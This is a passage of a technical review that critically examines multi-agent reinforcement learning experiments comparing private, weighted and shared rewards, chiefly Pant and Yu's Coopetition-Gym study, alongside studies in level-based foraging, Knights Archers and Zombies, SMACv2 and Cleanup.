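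The Coopetition-Gym study reports no confidence intervals for the three App Store gaps, but they can be roughly estimated from the reciprocity class as a whole. The gap for that class has an interval of about ±4 percentage points, based on ten seeds and five environments. If the App Store is about as noisy as the average environment in its class, seven seeds would give an interval of about ±11 points, which would include zero in all three arms. The gaps differ in sign, but on this estimate the data do not establish a reversal.

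Results from another environment, which simulates a platform and its developers, also call for caution. For four algorithms, the returns from the added seeds were 59% to 93% lower than those from the original seven. When Pant and Yu pooled the runs, the scores seemed to fall into two clusters, one around 3,000 and the other between about 42,000 and 117,000. A statistical test confirmed the two clusters for two of the three algorithms they tested. The clusters might partly reflect the reward, since the pooled runs came from all three reward arms. But if they come from the seeds, an average over seven runs depends heavily on how many of those runs fell in the upper cluster.

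The count of 11 environments is also weak evidence, because if the families were equally good, noise alone would change the leader in about ten of twenty environments. The direction of the changes is more informative. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as lopsided as 9 to 2 would occur 6.5% of the time, which is suggestive but does not meet the usual 5% threshold.

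The App Store pattern is also rare among the collective action environments. Independent learners led in four of the five under the weighted reward, so at most one can have switched to centralised methods when agents began to share payoffs.

### Is it the size of the reward?

Pant and Yu argue that the size or variance of the reward cannot explain the App Store result, because the gap would then shift steadily from the private reward to the weighted reward to the team mean. They say that it instead changes sign at the first step and then stays stable. But the gap falls at each step, from +8.1 to −1.7 to −3.5, which is consistent with an explanation based on size or variance.

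A better argument is based on the actual sizes of the rewards. If the agents behave identically, the private and team-mean rewards have the same average across agents, while the weighted reward is larger. *Environment Classes*, a Coopetition-Gym documentation page, gives Apple a weight of 0.3 on the large developers' payoff and 0.2 on the small developers' payoff. It gives the large developers a weight of 0.8 on Apple's payoff and the small ones 0.85. With equal payoffs and no other weights, the average weighted reward is about 1.7 times the average private reward. But the results under the two shared rewards, team-mean and weighted, resemble each other. If average size determined the leader, the team-mean results should resemble the private ones instead.

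The spread of the rewards does not fit the results either. Unless the agents' payoffs move strongly in opposite directions, the spread is smallest for the team mean and largest for the weighted reward. The private reward's spread lies in between, yet independent learners did best with it, so their performance probably does not rise or fall steadily with reward scale.

Two other explanations remain. The first is that the published settings might suit the best independent learner at the private reward's scale and work less well at both larger and smaller scales. The second is that noise from other agents' payoffs might slow independent learners more, because a centralised critic can remove part of it. This noise should be modest with only three agents, but so are the gaps. The study lacks the scale and noise controls that could test these explanations.

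### The extra term in the weighted reward

Pant and Yu attribute the App Store result to shared payoffs, but the weighted reward in this environment also includes the history-dependent term M_i. The team-mean arm shares payoffs without adding M_i, and the centralised methods also led under it, so the change of sign does not seem to require M_i.

The reciprocity part of M_i is also small in the App Store. It rewards an agent when a partner contributes more than its recent average and penalises the agent when the partner contributes less. With the documented settings, the small developers, who depend most on Apple, can gain or lose at most about 1.4 per step from reciprocity, compared with the payoff of 60 per step they could get by keeping their resources. M_i also includes a trust component in this class, but Pant and Yu do not say how large it is.

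The extra term matters far more in the collective action class. An agent's loyalty is its average recent contribution as a share of the maximum. A fully loyal agent receives a bonus equal to 80% of its teammates' average payoff, plus a refund of 30% of its own costs. An agent that steadily contributes 40% of the maximum therefore receives a loyalty bonus equal to 32% of its teammates' average payoff. This bonus is a form of payoff sharing, but unlike an ordinary interdependence weight, it also rewards an agent for its past contributions.

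### Four comparisons under one reward

Pant and Yu also compare the two families by mechanism class. ISAC was the best independent learner in all four. In ISAC, each agent uses soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm with an entropy bonus. A positive gap again means that the independent learner did better:

| Mechanism class | Best centralised method | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | QMIX | −4.8% | −6.7% to −2.8% |
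| Trust | COMA | +7.7% | +2.8% to +13.1% |
| Collective action | MASAC | +11.8% | +6.6% to +19.4% |
| Reciprocity | COMA | −2.9% | −6.8% to +1.5% |

Three of the intervals exclude zero, which is good evidence that the leader varies between classes. However, all four gaps come from the weighted arm, so they cannot show what happens when the reward changes. Each gap is also between algorithms that Pant and Yu picked as the best in their families, apparently using the same runs they used to estimate the gaps.

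Pant and Yu suggest that centralised critics do worse when the agents' own actions change their relationships, as in the trust and collective action classes. That fits the table, but they proposed it after seeing four results, one of which is unresolved. Their earlier description of the algorithms instead says that independent learners match or beat centralised methods in the trust and reciprocity classes, and that centralised methods have the advantage in the other two. The table contradicts this for collective action and doesn't support it for reciprocity. The earlier passage explains its pattern by saying that centralised training disrupts reciprocity, but since the table doesn't bear out the pattern, it gives no reason to accept the explanation either.

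The sizes of the leads are uncertain too. An appendix lists average returns for the same reward and nominally the same seeds, but there ISAC leads by 11.8% in the trust class and 6.6% in collective action. The signs are the same in both tables. MASAC sometimes broke down in the collective action class, and the sizes may differ because the two tables treat those runs differently.

### One environment dominates collective action

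ISAC's average return in the collective action class was 1,272,467. Its return was 5,539,736 in the Apache environment and between 90,548 and 424,560 in the other four, so Apache accounts for 87% of the class average. If MASAC had matched ISAC in the other four environments and trailed it only in Apache, the class gap could still have been 11.8%. ISAC or another independent learner led in four of the five environments, which supports the direction of the result, but the size of the gap depends mostly on Apache.

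Excluding failed runs makes the averages even harder to compare. Three centralised methods have no valid Apache returns under the weighted reward, and their class averages of about 130,000 to 150,000 are roughly a ninth of ISAC's. But if those averages cover only the other four environments, ISAC's average over the same four is about 206,000.

It is also unclear how strong the conflict between private and group interests is in this class. Pant and Yu say that four selfish agents would each contribute about 3.5 out of a possible 50. In their payoff formula, the team produces 25 × S^0.7 from a total contribution of S, each agent receives a quarter of the output, and contributing costs 1 per unit. An agent stops adding to its contribution when its share of the extra output no longer covers the cost:

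(25 × 0.7 / 4) × S^(−0.3) = 1

This gives S = 137, or about 34 each, which is nearly ten times the stated figure. Coopetition-Gym's *Environment Reference* gives a third value, 6.8, for the basic team environment. The environments may not all follow the printed formula, because Pant and Yu describe the production rule differently elsewhere. The discrepancy matters because they treat ISAC's contributions under the weighted reward, 35% to 45% of the maximum, as a sign of cooperation. If the formula is right, four selfish agents would contribute 68% of the maximum.

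### The families differ in other ways

ISAC ran in Stable-Baselines3, a widely used code library, while all nine centralised methods ran in code written for Coopetition-Gym, so every class-level comparison between the families also compares two implementations. Pant and Yu trained algorithms from both groups on two sets of machines using one shared seed. All 267 pairs of runs matched exactly, which is good evidence that the experiment is reproducible but does not show that the two implementations are equally good.

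It is also unclear how independent ISAC was. Coopetition-Gym's documentation recommends using Stable-Baselines3 through an interface that puts every agent's action in one list. An algorithm connected directly to that interface would be a single controller for all the agents. Pant and Yu say that ISAC trained a separate policy for each agent, so they presumably added code to separate the agents, but they do not describe it.

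QMIX and COMA, the best centralised methods in three classes, choose from a fixed set of actions, whereas ISAC can choose any contribution within the allowed range. The centralised methods' extra information may also have helped them less than usual, because independent learners could already see what the other agents had done in the 19 of 20 environments that *Environment Reference* lists as fully observable.

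Comparing closely related algorithms removes some of these differences. MASAC is the centralised relative of ISAC, and MAPPO is the centralised relative of IPPO, in which each agent uses PPO. Their average returns under the weighted reward were:

| Mechanism class | ISAC | MASAC | IPPO | MAPPO | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | 65,364 | 39,733 | 13,489 | 37,480 | 17,595 |
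| Trust | 65,496 | 54,771 | not listed | 28,990 | 32,418 |
| Collective action | 1,272,300 | 1,193,689 | 38,490 | 89,460 | 56,780 |
| Reciprocity | 122,285 | 85,620 | 31,450 | 62,120 | 42,680 |

Independent soft actor-critic (ISAC) beat the centralised version in every class. With PPO, the centralised version won wherever the table lists both. The choice of base algorithm made more difference than the choice between independent and centralised training, so the claim that independent learners lead holds for ISAC but not for independent learners in general.

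IPPO scored below random play in all three classes where it appears. Selfish learning could explain this under the private reward, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but the result is harder to explain under the weighted reward, which IPPO was supposed to maximise. More likely causes are unsuitable settings, a bug in the code, or training that settled early on a bad policy. Two other algorithms that ran in Stable-Baselines3 also scored below random play in at least two classes. Their low rankings are weak evidence about independent learning in general.

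### The runs that broke down

The most dramatic effect of the reward was on MADDPG, MATD3 and M3DDPG, three related centralised methods with deterministic policies. In the Apache environment, many of their runs ended in numerical errors. Each algorithm had thirteen seeds per arm:

| Reward | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| Private | 4 of 39 |
| Weighted | 39 of 39 |
| Team-mean | 39 of 39 |

MASAC, ISAC and LOLA, another independent learner, completed their Apache runs under all three rewards. The three failing algorithms would have looked unusable in this environment if the benchmark had only the weighted reward, and mostly reliable if it had only the private reward. Pant and Yu present this as a central argument for reward-type ablation. The difference between 4 failures and 39 is far too large to be due to chance, unlike the small App Store gaps.

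They considered three causes. Sharing payoffs might create interactions that the critic cannot handle, the shared rewards might be too large, or the critic's learning rate might be too high. To test these, they retrained the three algorithms with each reward, using three learning rates and five seeds, for a total of 135 runs. The lowest learning rate was a hundredth of the highest. Each run lasted 100,000 steps instead of a million.

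All 135 runs failed at step 120, including the 45 with the private reward. Taken at face value, this means the algorithms can fail without payoff sharing, and lowering the learning rate does not help. Pant and Yu attribute the failures to an early instability in how these algorithms update their critics in this environment.

That leaves the original difference unexplained. In the long runs, 35 of 39 private-reward runs survived and none of the 78 shared-reward runs did. These algorithms store some experience before they start learning from it. The short runs started learning at step 120 and the long runs at step 300. To reconcile the two experiments, Pant and Yu suggest that the extra experience before the first critic update allowed most of the long private-reward runs to survive.

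This explanation could be true, but it is incomplete. The extra experience is only 180 steps, or three episodes. The delay was also the same for all three rewards in the long runs, so by itself it cannot explain why only private runs survived. The reward must still have mattered, perhaps because larger rewards needed more stored experience to be safe. Pant and Yu did not test this explanation by changing the step of the first update. Repeating the short experiment at one learning rate, with the first update at step 300, would take only 45 runs. The original 135 runs cost about $250.

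Every run failed at the same step, even with a hundredfold reduction in the learning rate, which suggests that the error arose while the computer was calculating the update. If the updates were merely too big, the lower rate should have delayed or prevented the failure. One possible cause is mixed precision, which the software uses to speed up these algorithms. It does some of the arithmetic in a 16-bit format, and the usual version of that format cannot represent numbers above 65,504. Large rewards could exceed that limit. But MASAC also uses mixed precision and did not fail in this environment, so this would be at most part of the explanation. Running a few of the failed cases with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would test this explanation.

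Elsewhere in their report, Pant and Yu write more cautiously that the experiments have not isolated the cause, and they leave that work to a future paper. This summarizes the evidence better than the claim that the follow-up ruled out payoff sharing and reward size.

### Which Apache environment?

The study's tables list five agents for the Apache environment, but its account of the failed runs mentions six. In Coopetition-Gym, *ApacheProject-v0* has between 8 and 40 agents, depending on the project phase, and 40 by default.

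The reported returns do not fit the smaller numbers. With the collective action constants, five agents can earn at most 943 per step in total (25 × 250^0.7 − 250), when each contributes the maximum of 50. That is about 57,000 over a 60-step episode, and even 40 agents could reach only about 187,000. Yet Pant and Yu report that MADDPG and MATD3 averaged about 643,000 under the private reward, which includes no bonuses or shared payoffs. So either the environment used other constants, or the logged returns are something other than one episode's total payoff.

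This affects the collective action average as well as the failed runs, because the same environment dominates that average. It also makes the follow-up harder to interpret, because a change in the number of agents or the size of the payoffs could explain why private runs failed in one experiment but not the other.

### What do the logged returns measure?

The follow-up contains another puzzle. For each seed, the first recorded return was identical in all 27 combinations of algorithm, reward and learning rate. It came at step 60, before any learning, so it makes sense that the agents had taken the same actions and received the same payoffs. But if the software had logged the rewards that the agents were trained on, the weighted arm should have had a different return. (The private and team-mean rewards add up to the same total across agents, so a match between those two arms is no surprise.)

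There are two obvious explanations. The software may have logged returns on a common scale, such as total payoff, regardless of which reward the agents were learning from. Or the reward switch may have had no effect in the follow-up, so all 135 runs used the same reward. In the second case, the follow-up would not test whether the failures depend on the reward.

The documentation does not settle the question. *Environment Classes* describes one function that computes rewards and mentions no setting for choosing among them. The *API Reference* names no such setting for creating a multi-agent environment either, although it allows unlisted options. The documentation's home page says that agents maximise the weighted reward. At least some of these pages describe an earlier version of the software than the one in the study. Pant and Yu do list separate commands for private and team-mean training,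 so the switch may be in the code that runs the experiments. Replaying fixed actions in all three arms and recording the rewards that reach the algorithm would answer the question, but Pant and Yu do not report such a check.

The answer changes the meaning of another main result, the share of the return due to other agents' payoffs, calculated as described in the previous section. Pant and Yu report a median share of 24% in the trust class, 29% in reciprocity, 31% in interdependence and 60% in collective action. They interpret these figures as showing how much each class depends on payoff sharing.

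If each arm's return is measured in its own reward, much of the share arises without any change in behaviour. In the reciprocity class, the documented weights alone give shares of 33%, 55% and 64% in the three symmetric environments. If payoffs are equal, they give about 35% in the gift exchange environment and 42% in the App Store. These figures leave out M_i. Their median is 42%, well above the reported median of 29%. On this reading, total payoff was typically about 18% lower when the agents' rewards included one another's payoffs.

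If all the returns are instead total payoffs, a 29% share means total payoff was 41% *higher* in the weighted arm. The same published number therefore supports opposite conclusions about whether sharing payoffs helped the group.

Other results are ambiguous. Pant and Yu report that in the collective action class, the share grows with the number of agents roughly as 1 − 1/n. Weights of 1 would give this result if behaviour stayed the same, which suggests that each arm used its own reward. But they describe four algorithms with median shares below 20%, including IPPO and MAPPO, as largely insensitive to payoff sharing. An algorithm that behaves the same in both arms has a share near zero only if the returns are on a common scale.

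The App Store gaps are less vulnerable to this problem because each one compares two algorithms within the same arm. Even if the private and team-mean arms were scored with their own rewards, their returns still add up to total payoff, so the change of sign between them is meaningful. The gap in the weighted arm is harder to interpret because its score might count some agents' payoffs more than others'.

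### What others can check

Pant and Yu have released the code, the training data and a separate dataset on how the environments respond to selfish behaviour, all under licences that allow reuse. They report results that weaken their own explanations, including the 135 failures. They checked that 351 of the 360 combinations of algorithm and environment run without errors, and the other nine are the two-agent cases they excluded by design. Much of the criticism above is possible only because they published so much detail.

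Several announced papers, including one on the failed runs and one on statistical methods, do not seem to have appeared by December 2026, nor does a later version of the study or an independent replication. In May 2026, Coopetition-Gym's *Benchmark Results* page still described its comparisons of algorithms as forthcoming.

The documentation's home page summarises an earlier benchmark of 760 experiments in the interdependence and trust classes. In that benchmark, a policy that always contributed half of its resources beat every learning algorithm. The May study reports that ISAC beat the best fixed policy by 0.6% to 1.3% in the collective action environments, but its rankings for the other classes leave out the fixed policies. If a fixed policy still beats both families in those classes, a change in which family leads would matter less to anyone choosing an algorithm.

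The released data should be enough to answer that question and to test the main claim more cleanly. In the interdependence class, the weighted reward has no extra term, and centralised methods led in all five environments. The corresponding gaps between methods under the private reward, with intervals and on a common measure, would show whether payoff sharing changes which methods lead in that class. A researcher could calculate them for fixed pairs of algorithms, such as ISAC and MASAC, without training anything new.

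## What reward swaps have found elsewhere

In several other games, researchers have changed the reward and kept the environment the same, usually for reasons other than testing a ranking of algorithms. Most trained only one algorithm, so they could not show whether a new reward would reverse a ranking. Their experiments still show how much changing the reward can affect performance, and give some idea why.

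### A new leader in level-based foraging

Outside Coopetition-Gym, the closest match to a reward-type ablation is Atrazhev's study of level-based foraging, the grid game in which agents combine their strength to lift food. The study tested whether a joint reward is better than individual rewards for centralised training, as most of the field had assumed, by comparing seven algorithms under both rewards. IQL (independent Q-learning), IPPO and IA2C are independent learners; IA2C uses advantage actor-critic, an older and simpler relative of PPO. MAPPO and MAA2C add a centralised critic to IPPO and IA2C. The other two, VDN and QMIX, are value-decomposition methods.

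The joint reward gave every agent the sum of all agents' payoffs. Each algorithm played four scenarios with ten seeds, after a separate search for good settings under each reward. The searches used just three seeds and one scenario, but they make it less likely that a change in the algorithms' ranking came from settings that suited only one reward.

With individual rewards, QMIX became the top performer, with the highest maximum return in all four scenarios. MAPPO also improved, as did IPPO in all but one scenario, while MAA2C and IA2C got worse. The direction of the change therefore followed the base algorithm, PPO or A2C, rather than whether it had a centralised critic. In Coopetition-Gym's results, too, the base algorithm mattered more than the choice between independent and centralised training.

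The descriptions of the results for the other two algorithms contradict each other. VDN does badly with joint rewards according to one passage, but with individual rewards according to the discussion and conclusion. With individual rewards in the larger scenarios, IQL declines according to one passage and improves according to another. It is also unclear how VDN and QMIX, which need a single team reward, learned from individual ones. If the program summed the individual rewards, each method would have had the same reward in both arms, apart from any rescaling.

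The top-scoring algorithm changes with the reward, but this does not establish a reversal. Although the study gives a 95% interval for each algorithm's score, its significance tests compare the variances of the results, not the differences between the algorithms' scores.

How the agents' returns are combined determines whether the two arms' scores are comparable. The scenarios and most of the settings came from *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), in which the agents' returns add up to 1 when they collect all the food. Under the joint reward, each agent receives that sum, so its return is also 1. Adding up the agents' returns in the individual-reward arm therefore puts both arms on the same scale. Averaging them would cap the score at 1/2 with two agents and 1/3 with three, which would make every algorithm look worse under individual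 rewards. Either method would rank the algorithms within an arm in the same order.

In two of the four scenarios, changing the reward cannot have created a conflict of interest. The two agents in these scenarios must lift every piece of food together, and each receives a share that depends on its level. If their levels are 1 and 2, they always receive 1/3 and 2/3 of each item's value. Each agent's individual reward is then a fixed fraction of the joint reward throughout the episode, so the same actions are best under both. Any real change in ranking in these scenarios must come from the size of the rewards or from how the fractions vary between episodes. Only in the other two scenarios, which have three agents, can some agents take food without the rest.

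Measurements during training suggest why results differed between PPO and actor-critic methods. Under the joint reward, the critics in IPPO and MAPPO settled within about 100 episodes, and the policies improved little afterwards. Individual rewards produced larger and more varied prediction errors, which seem to have kept these algorithms exploring. In MAA2C, the same variation apparently kept the critic from settling. When episodes lasted 50 steps instead of 25, MAA2C went on improving under individual rewards, so slow learning may explain part of its deficit. This explanation is still a conjecture because the experiments did not vary the prediction errors separately from the reward.

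### Seven rewards for knights and archers

*Emergent Coalitions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ševčík, 2026) compares seven rewards, more than any other study here. The agents play a version of the video game Knights, Archers and Zombies, in which two knights and two archers hold off zombies coming down the screen. Some zombies carry shields that only a knight can break. Ševčík trained one algorithm, MAPPO, with five seeds for each reward and the same settings. The common measure was episode length, up to 900 steps.

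Ševčík also repeated the experiment with three ways of assigning policy networks to agents: one network for each role, a separate one for each agent, and one for all four. This makes it possible to check whether the reward changes a ranking, here a ranking of network designs. The average episode lengths were:

| Reward | One network per role | One per agent | One for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 701.1 | 509.8 | 504.3 |
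| Shared | 608.8 | 508.2 | 585.5 |
| Coalition | 583.3 | 538.1 | 479.7 |
| Baseline | 556.3 | 510.0 | 379.0 |
| Egalitarian | 552.8 | 456.5 | 439.0 |
| Zero-sum | 534.4 | 428.4 | 402.3 |
| Territorial | 431.7 | 431.2 | 361.1 |

One network per role came first under every reward, so a designer would make the same choice whichever reward they tested. But its lead over separate networks varied greatly, from 191 steps under the survival reward to half a step under the territorial one. The difference between those two leads is 4.7 times its standard error, which is hard to attribute to chance even though these are the most extreme of the seven arms. A designer who had tested only the territorial reward would have concluded that separate networks were just as good.

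The other two designs did switch order, with separate networks beating a single network under six rewards but losing by 77 steps under the shared reward. That loss has a standard error of about 48 steps, so it could easily be chance. The Gail–Simon statistic for the seven arms is 2.6, far below the 5% cut-off of 8.4. Even if Ševčík had named the baseline and shared rewards in advance, the statistic would have fallen just short of the two-arm cut-off of 2.71.

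The survival reward produced the longest episodes, but it had an advantage in the comparison because it is close to what the score measures. It rewards agents for each step that they and their teammates stay alive and penalises them when a teammate dies. None of the survival, egalitarian and territorial rewards is a way of sharing payoffs. The egalitarian reward penalises unequal experience points, and the territorial reward gives each role one half of the screen.

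Three of the arms redistribute or share payoffs. Under the baseline reward, each agent receives the points for its own kills. The shared reward splits half of those points among all the agents that attacked in the same step. The zero-sum reward gives the killer a 20% bonus at the other agents' expense. The coalition reward lets the killer keep all its points and gives nearby allies a further 70% to split, which increases the total. With one network per role, the differences from the baseline were +52 steps for the shared reward, +27 for the coalition reward and −22 for the zero-sum reward. Each difference is smaller than twice its standard error.

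The shared and zero-sum rewards may have changed so little because moving points between agents leaves the team's total unchanged. In Ševčík's outline of MAPPO, all the agents share one advantage, computed from a single team reward. If the program worked this way, these two arms would have been almost identical to the baseline. But the outline could be a simplification, since the thesis describes the rewards as belonging to individual agents.

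Two further experiments suggest that the effect of a reward depends on the details of the environment. In the first, Ševčík let archers break shields as well, and the survival reward went from 92 steps ahead of the shared reward to 95 steps behind. Each difference is more than 2.5 times its standard error, although these two rewards stand out partly because they had the best results. In the original game, the survival reward had trained knights to hold the front line while archers fired from behind, which was less useful once archers could break shields themselves.

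In the second, Ševčík let the agents see the whole map instead of a radius of 400 pixels. This shortened episodes by 117 steps under the survival reward but lengthened them by 58 under the shared reward. The loss under the survival reward is clear, but the gain under the shared reward is less than twice its standard error, so the extra information may have made little difference there.

### Little change in Space Invaders

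*Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* reports that changing the reward had hardly any effect in the two-player version of Space Invaders. Each player normally scores points for the aliens it shoots. With the team reward, both players received the sum of their points. Neither the independent learners nor MAPPO, with or without memory, did much better or worse under it. The paper describes two runs per algorithm, one with each reward, but also states that all experiments used five seeds, so "runs" may mean settings here.

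The researchers had expected the team reward to hurt independent learners, which cannot tell whose shot earned the points. They suggest that identical rewards may have helped these learners connect their own actions with their partner's. A simpler explanation is that the team reward added too little noise to matter, because there are only two agents and their tasks are nearly separate. The players can pass through each other and do not need to coordinate to get a high score.

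The interpretation also depends on what the training curves measure. If they show the players' combined score in both arms, similar curves mean similar play. But if they show one player's reward, the team arm's curve counts both players' points and the individual arm's counts only one player's. Similar curves would then mean that the team reward had roughly halved the combined score.

### Individual credit in StarCraft

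The StarCraft benchmark in which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found independent learning so effective gives all its units a team reward. Pais and Higgins (2026), in *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry*, trained MAPPO under two different rewards in SMACv2, a later version of the benchmark. Five units fight five enemies, and the game draws each unit's type at random at the start of an episode. In one arm, every unit received the same team-averaged reward. In the other, each unit received a share of the reward in proportion to the damage it had done. The total reward was the same in both arms, so a larger team reward would not explain a difference in results.

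They scored both arms by the share of battles won against the game's built-in opponent. They also tested the agents with and without information about their own unit type:

| Agents know their own type | Individual reward | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 48% | 39% |
| No | 39% | 24% |

Individual rewards gave more wins in both conditions, although winning is a result for the whole team. But each cell had only three seeds. The first gap, 9 points, is smaller than its standard error of 11. The second, 15 points, is more convincing, but a t-test that allows for unequal variances gives p of about 0.06.

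Pais and Higgins mainly wanted to know whether a shared reward makes agents too alike to take on different roles. They trained a simple classifier to predict a unit's type from its network's internal state. The classifier was right about 73% of the time with individual rewards and 75% with the shared reward, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 49% under both rewards when the agents could not see their own type. The reward had no visible effect on how the network represented roles. The units' actions differed somewhat more from one another under individual rewards, but the shared-reward runs varied so much that this difference is also uncertain.

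Pais and Higgins compared individual and shared rewards in Tribal Village, a grid world with 48 agents. The team with individual rewards had a return of 1,103 and the team with shared rewards 898, yet each won 84.4% of its 64 test games. Whether the reward appears to have an effect therefore depends on whether returns or wins are measured. The comparison used only one trained network per reward type, so even the difference in returns may reflect luck in training.

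These experiments used only one learning algorithm, so they cannot show whether an independent learner would still match centralised methods in StarCraft with individual rewards. A researcher could test this by training IPPO in the same two arms and comparing its gap from MAPPO in each.

### Partial sharing in Cleanup

The experiments above mostly compared individual rewards with full sharing. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) tested a case between those extremes by dividing agents into teams and rewarding each agent with its team's average payoff. Agents therefore had the same interests as their teammates but not as everyone else. This reward is a weighted sum of all agents' payoffs, where the weight is 1 divided by the team size for each member of the agent's team, including itself, and 0 for everyone else.

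The main test was Cleanup, the game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. Six independent PPO agents played it as one team of six, two teams of three, three teams of two, or six individuals, with eight trials of each. Averaging payoffs within teams does not change the total, so the average reward of all six agents can be compared between team structures.

Earlier studies had found that the group earned most when everyone shared all rewards. In this experiment, two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more than one team of six. When the six acted as individuals, they earned little because too few of them cleaned the river.

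Radke and colleagues attribute the result to how the agents divided the work. When all six shared a reward, usually four cleaned and two picked apples. When they were split into smaller teams, usually two of the six cleaned and four picked. Two cleaners were enough to keep the river clean, so the extra cleaners in the large team were unnecessary. They would have gained from the better division, since each received a sixth of the reward for every apple. Their incentives were therefore sound, and they probably failed to learn which of their actions helped.

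Rewards were less equal with three teams of two than with two teams of three, because one pair picked apples while the other two pairs supplied the cleaners. Ranking the two team structures by lowest payoff might give a different order than ranking them by total payoff.

Radke and colleagues also studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 30 agents. Cooperating lowered an agent's reward by 1 and raised its partner's by 2, 5 or 10, depending on the version. The agents could see which team their partner belonged to. Since cooperating with an outsider lowers the team's average reward, the agents had a reason to cooperate only with teammates. With five teams of six, they learned to do so when the partner gained 2. When the partner gained 5, they learned to cooperate with everybody, and the population's reward was about as high as with full sharing.

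Radke and colleagues interpret this as a cooperative convention that spread from teammates to outsiders. Noise may also have contributed. Cooperating with an outsider lowers the average reward of a team of six by 1/6 in both versions, but the average varies more in the second, where the benefits are larger. The agents could therefore have detected the loss in the first version and missed it in the second. If so, the reward's incentives alone would poorly predict which strategy an algorithm learns.

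### Why small teams can learn better

*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) offers a theory of why partial sharing works. It concerns actions such as cleaning, which earn nothing directly but allow somebody to earn a reward later. An agent on its own receives nothing while it cleans, but an agent with teammates may receive a share of an apple that one of them picks at that moment. This is more likely in a larger team. If each teammate independently has a 10% chance of picking an apple at any step, the cleaning agent's chance of receiving a share is 10% in a team of two, 27% in a team of four and 41% in a team of six.

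The disadvantage is that each agent has less effect on the reward. Radke and colleagues proved that the team's average payoff approaches a constant as the team grows, so it eventually carries no information about any one agent's actions. They conclude that the best team size is large enough for useful actions to earn a reward but small enough for agents to recognise their own contribution.

The theory is less complete than this suggests. When a teammate collects an apple, an agent gets the same reward whether it was cleaning or standing still, so it still has to discover that cleaning leads to more apples. Rescaling the rewards can undo the shrinking variance of the average, but the noise from teammates remains a problem.

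The experiments used a single team and increased its size. In a simple game with four states, one agent has to visit a place that gives no reward before others can collect one. A single agent earned 25% of the best possible result, and a team of two earned 67%. This share fell as teams grew beyond two agents. The comparison adjusts for team size and is based on 50 trials.

In Cleanup, teams of two and four did best, with ten trials for each size. A team of three did slightly worse because two agents cleaned and only one picked apples. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, and two of them kept cleaning the same stretch of river. In Neural MMO, a larger game where agents must find both food and water, teams of two, three and four did best.

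The Cleanup result is weaker evidence about rewards than the earlier experiment with six agents, because adding a teammate also adds an agent to the map. Six agents share the same orchard that two would, so the average per agent can fall even if they learn just as well. The 2022 experiment avoids this problem by keeping six agents and changing only how they share rewards.

Willis and colleagues also got their best results in Clean Up and Commons Harvest from partial reward sharing. They gave every pair of agents the same weight, so the benefit does not seem to require separate teams.

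### Where the results agree

The table sets out what each experiment compared and how far its results go.

| Environment | Learning methods | Rewards compared | Seeds per arm | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-based foraging | Seven algorithms | Individual, joint | 10 | Return | New leader, no test for a reversal |
| Knights, Archers and Zombies | MAPPO with three network designs | Seven | 5 | Episode length | Same leader, but the size of its lead changed |
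| Space Invaders | Independent learners and two versions of MAPPO | Individual, team | Five, or possibly one | Reward per episode | Little change |
| SMACv2 | MAPPO | Individual, shared | 3 | Battles won | More wins with individual rewards, but uncertain |
| Tribal Village | One algorithm | Individual, shared | 1 | Return and games won | Different returns, equal wins |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Deep Q-network | From individual to fully shared | 5 | Average reward | Partial sharing about equal to full sharing when the benefit was 5 or 10 |
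| Cleanup, six agents | Independent PPO | From individual to fully shared | 8 | Average reward | Partial sharing best |

Cleanup most strongly supports the idea that reward type matters most when private and group interests conflict. Agents with private rewards earned little there, and sharing rewards helped a great deal. In Space Invaders, where a player can do well without its partner's help, reward type made little difference. But reward type can have a large effect even without a conflict of interest. The two foraging scenarios in which agents have to lift everything together have no such conflict, yet a change in the algorithms' ranking there would still matter to anyone choosing between them.

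Across these studies, a full team reward also did not always produce the best team result. Partial sharing beat it in Cleanup, and several algorithms did better with individual rewards in level-based foraging. The StarCraft results suggest the same. In each case, the benefit of a reward that agents could more easily connect with their own actions may have outweighed the loss of alignment, as Wolpert and Lawson found in their systems of 50 agents. The main exceptions are MAA2C and IA2C, which did better in foraging with the joint reward.

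Findings are much less consistent on which algorithms benefit from a particular reward. In Coopetition-Gym's App Store, centralised methods overtook independent ones when agents shared payoffs. In level-based foraging, MAPPO and IPPO moved in the same direction, as did MAA2C and IA2C. In Space Invaders, neither family moved much. A researcher who knew only whether a method was independent or centralised could not have predicted these results.

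## What a reward-type ablation cannot establish

Even an ablation with good controls and plenty of seeds covers only the rewards, environments and partners that the experimenter chose. An algorithm that leads in every arm may still lose under an untested reward.

### Rewards outside the usual three

The private, weighted and team-mean rewards make each agent either indifferent or well-disposed towards the others. Pant and Yu keep their weights between 0 and 1, so no agent is rewarded for another's loss. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of social dilemmas, offers more reward options but also leaves out envy. One option is *social value orientation*, which *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) introduced to this field. It converts the ratio between the other agents' average payoff and the agent's own into an angle, and penalises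 the agent for deviating from a target angle. With payoffs of 12, 9 and 6 in the coin game, the first agent's angle is 32°, 13° below the 45° that represents equal shares. *SocialJax* allows targets from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic).

*Inequity aversion* combines goodwill and envy. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) takes the formula from behavioural economics:

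R_i = π_i − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(π_j − π_i, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(π_i − π_j, 0)

Both sums run over every other agent j. α sets how much an agent dislikes being behind, and β sets how much it dislikes being ahead. For two players, *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) rewrites the formula as a pair of weighted sums. A player who is ahead puts a weight of β on the other's payoff and 1 − β on its own, while a player who is behind uses −α and 1 + α. A fixed interdependence weight cannot represent both cases, because the weight on the other's payoff changes with who is ahead.

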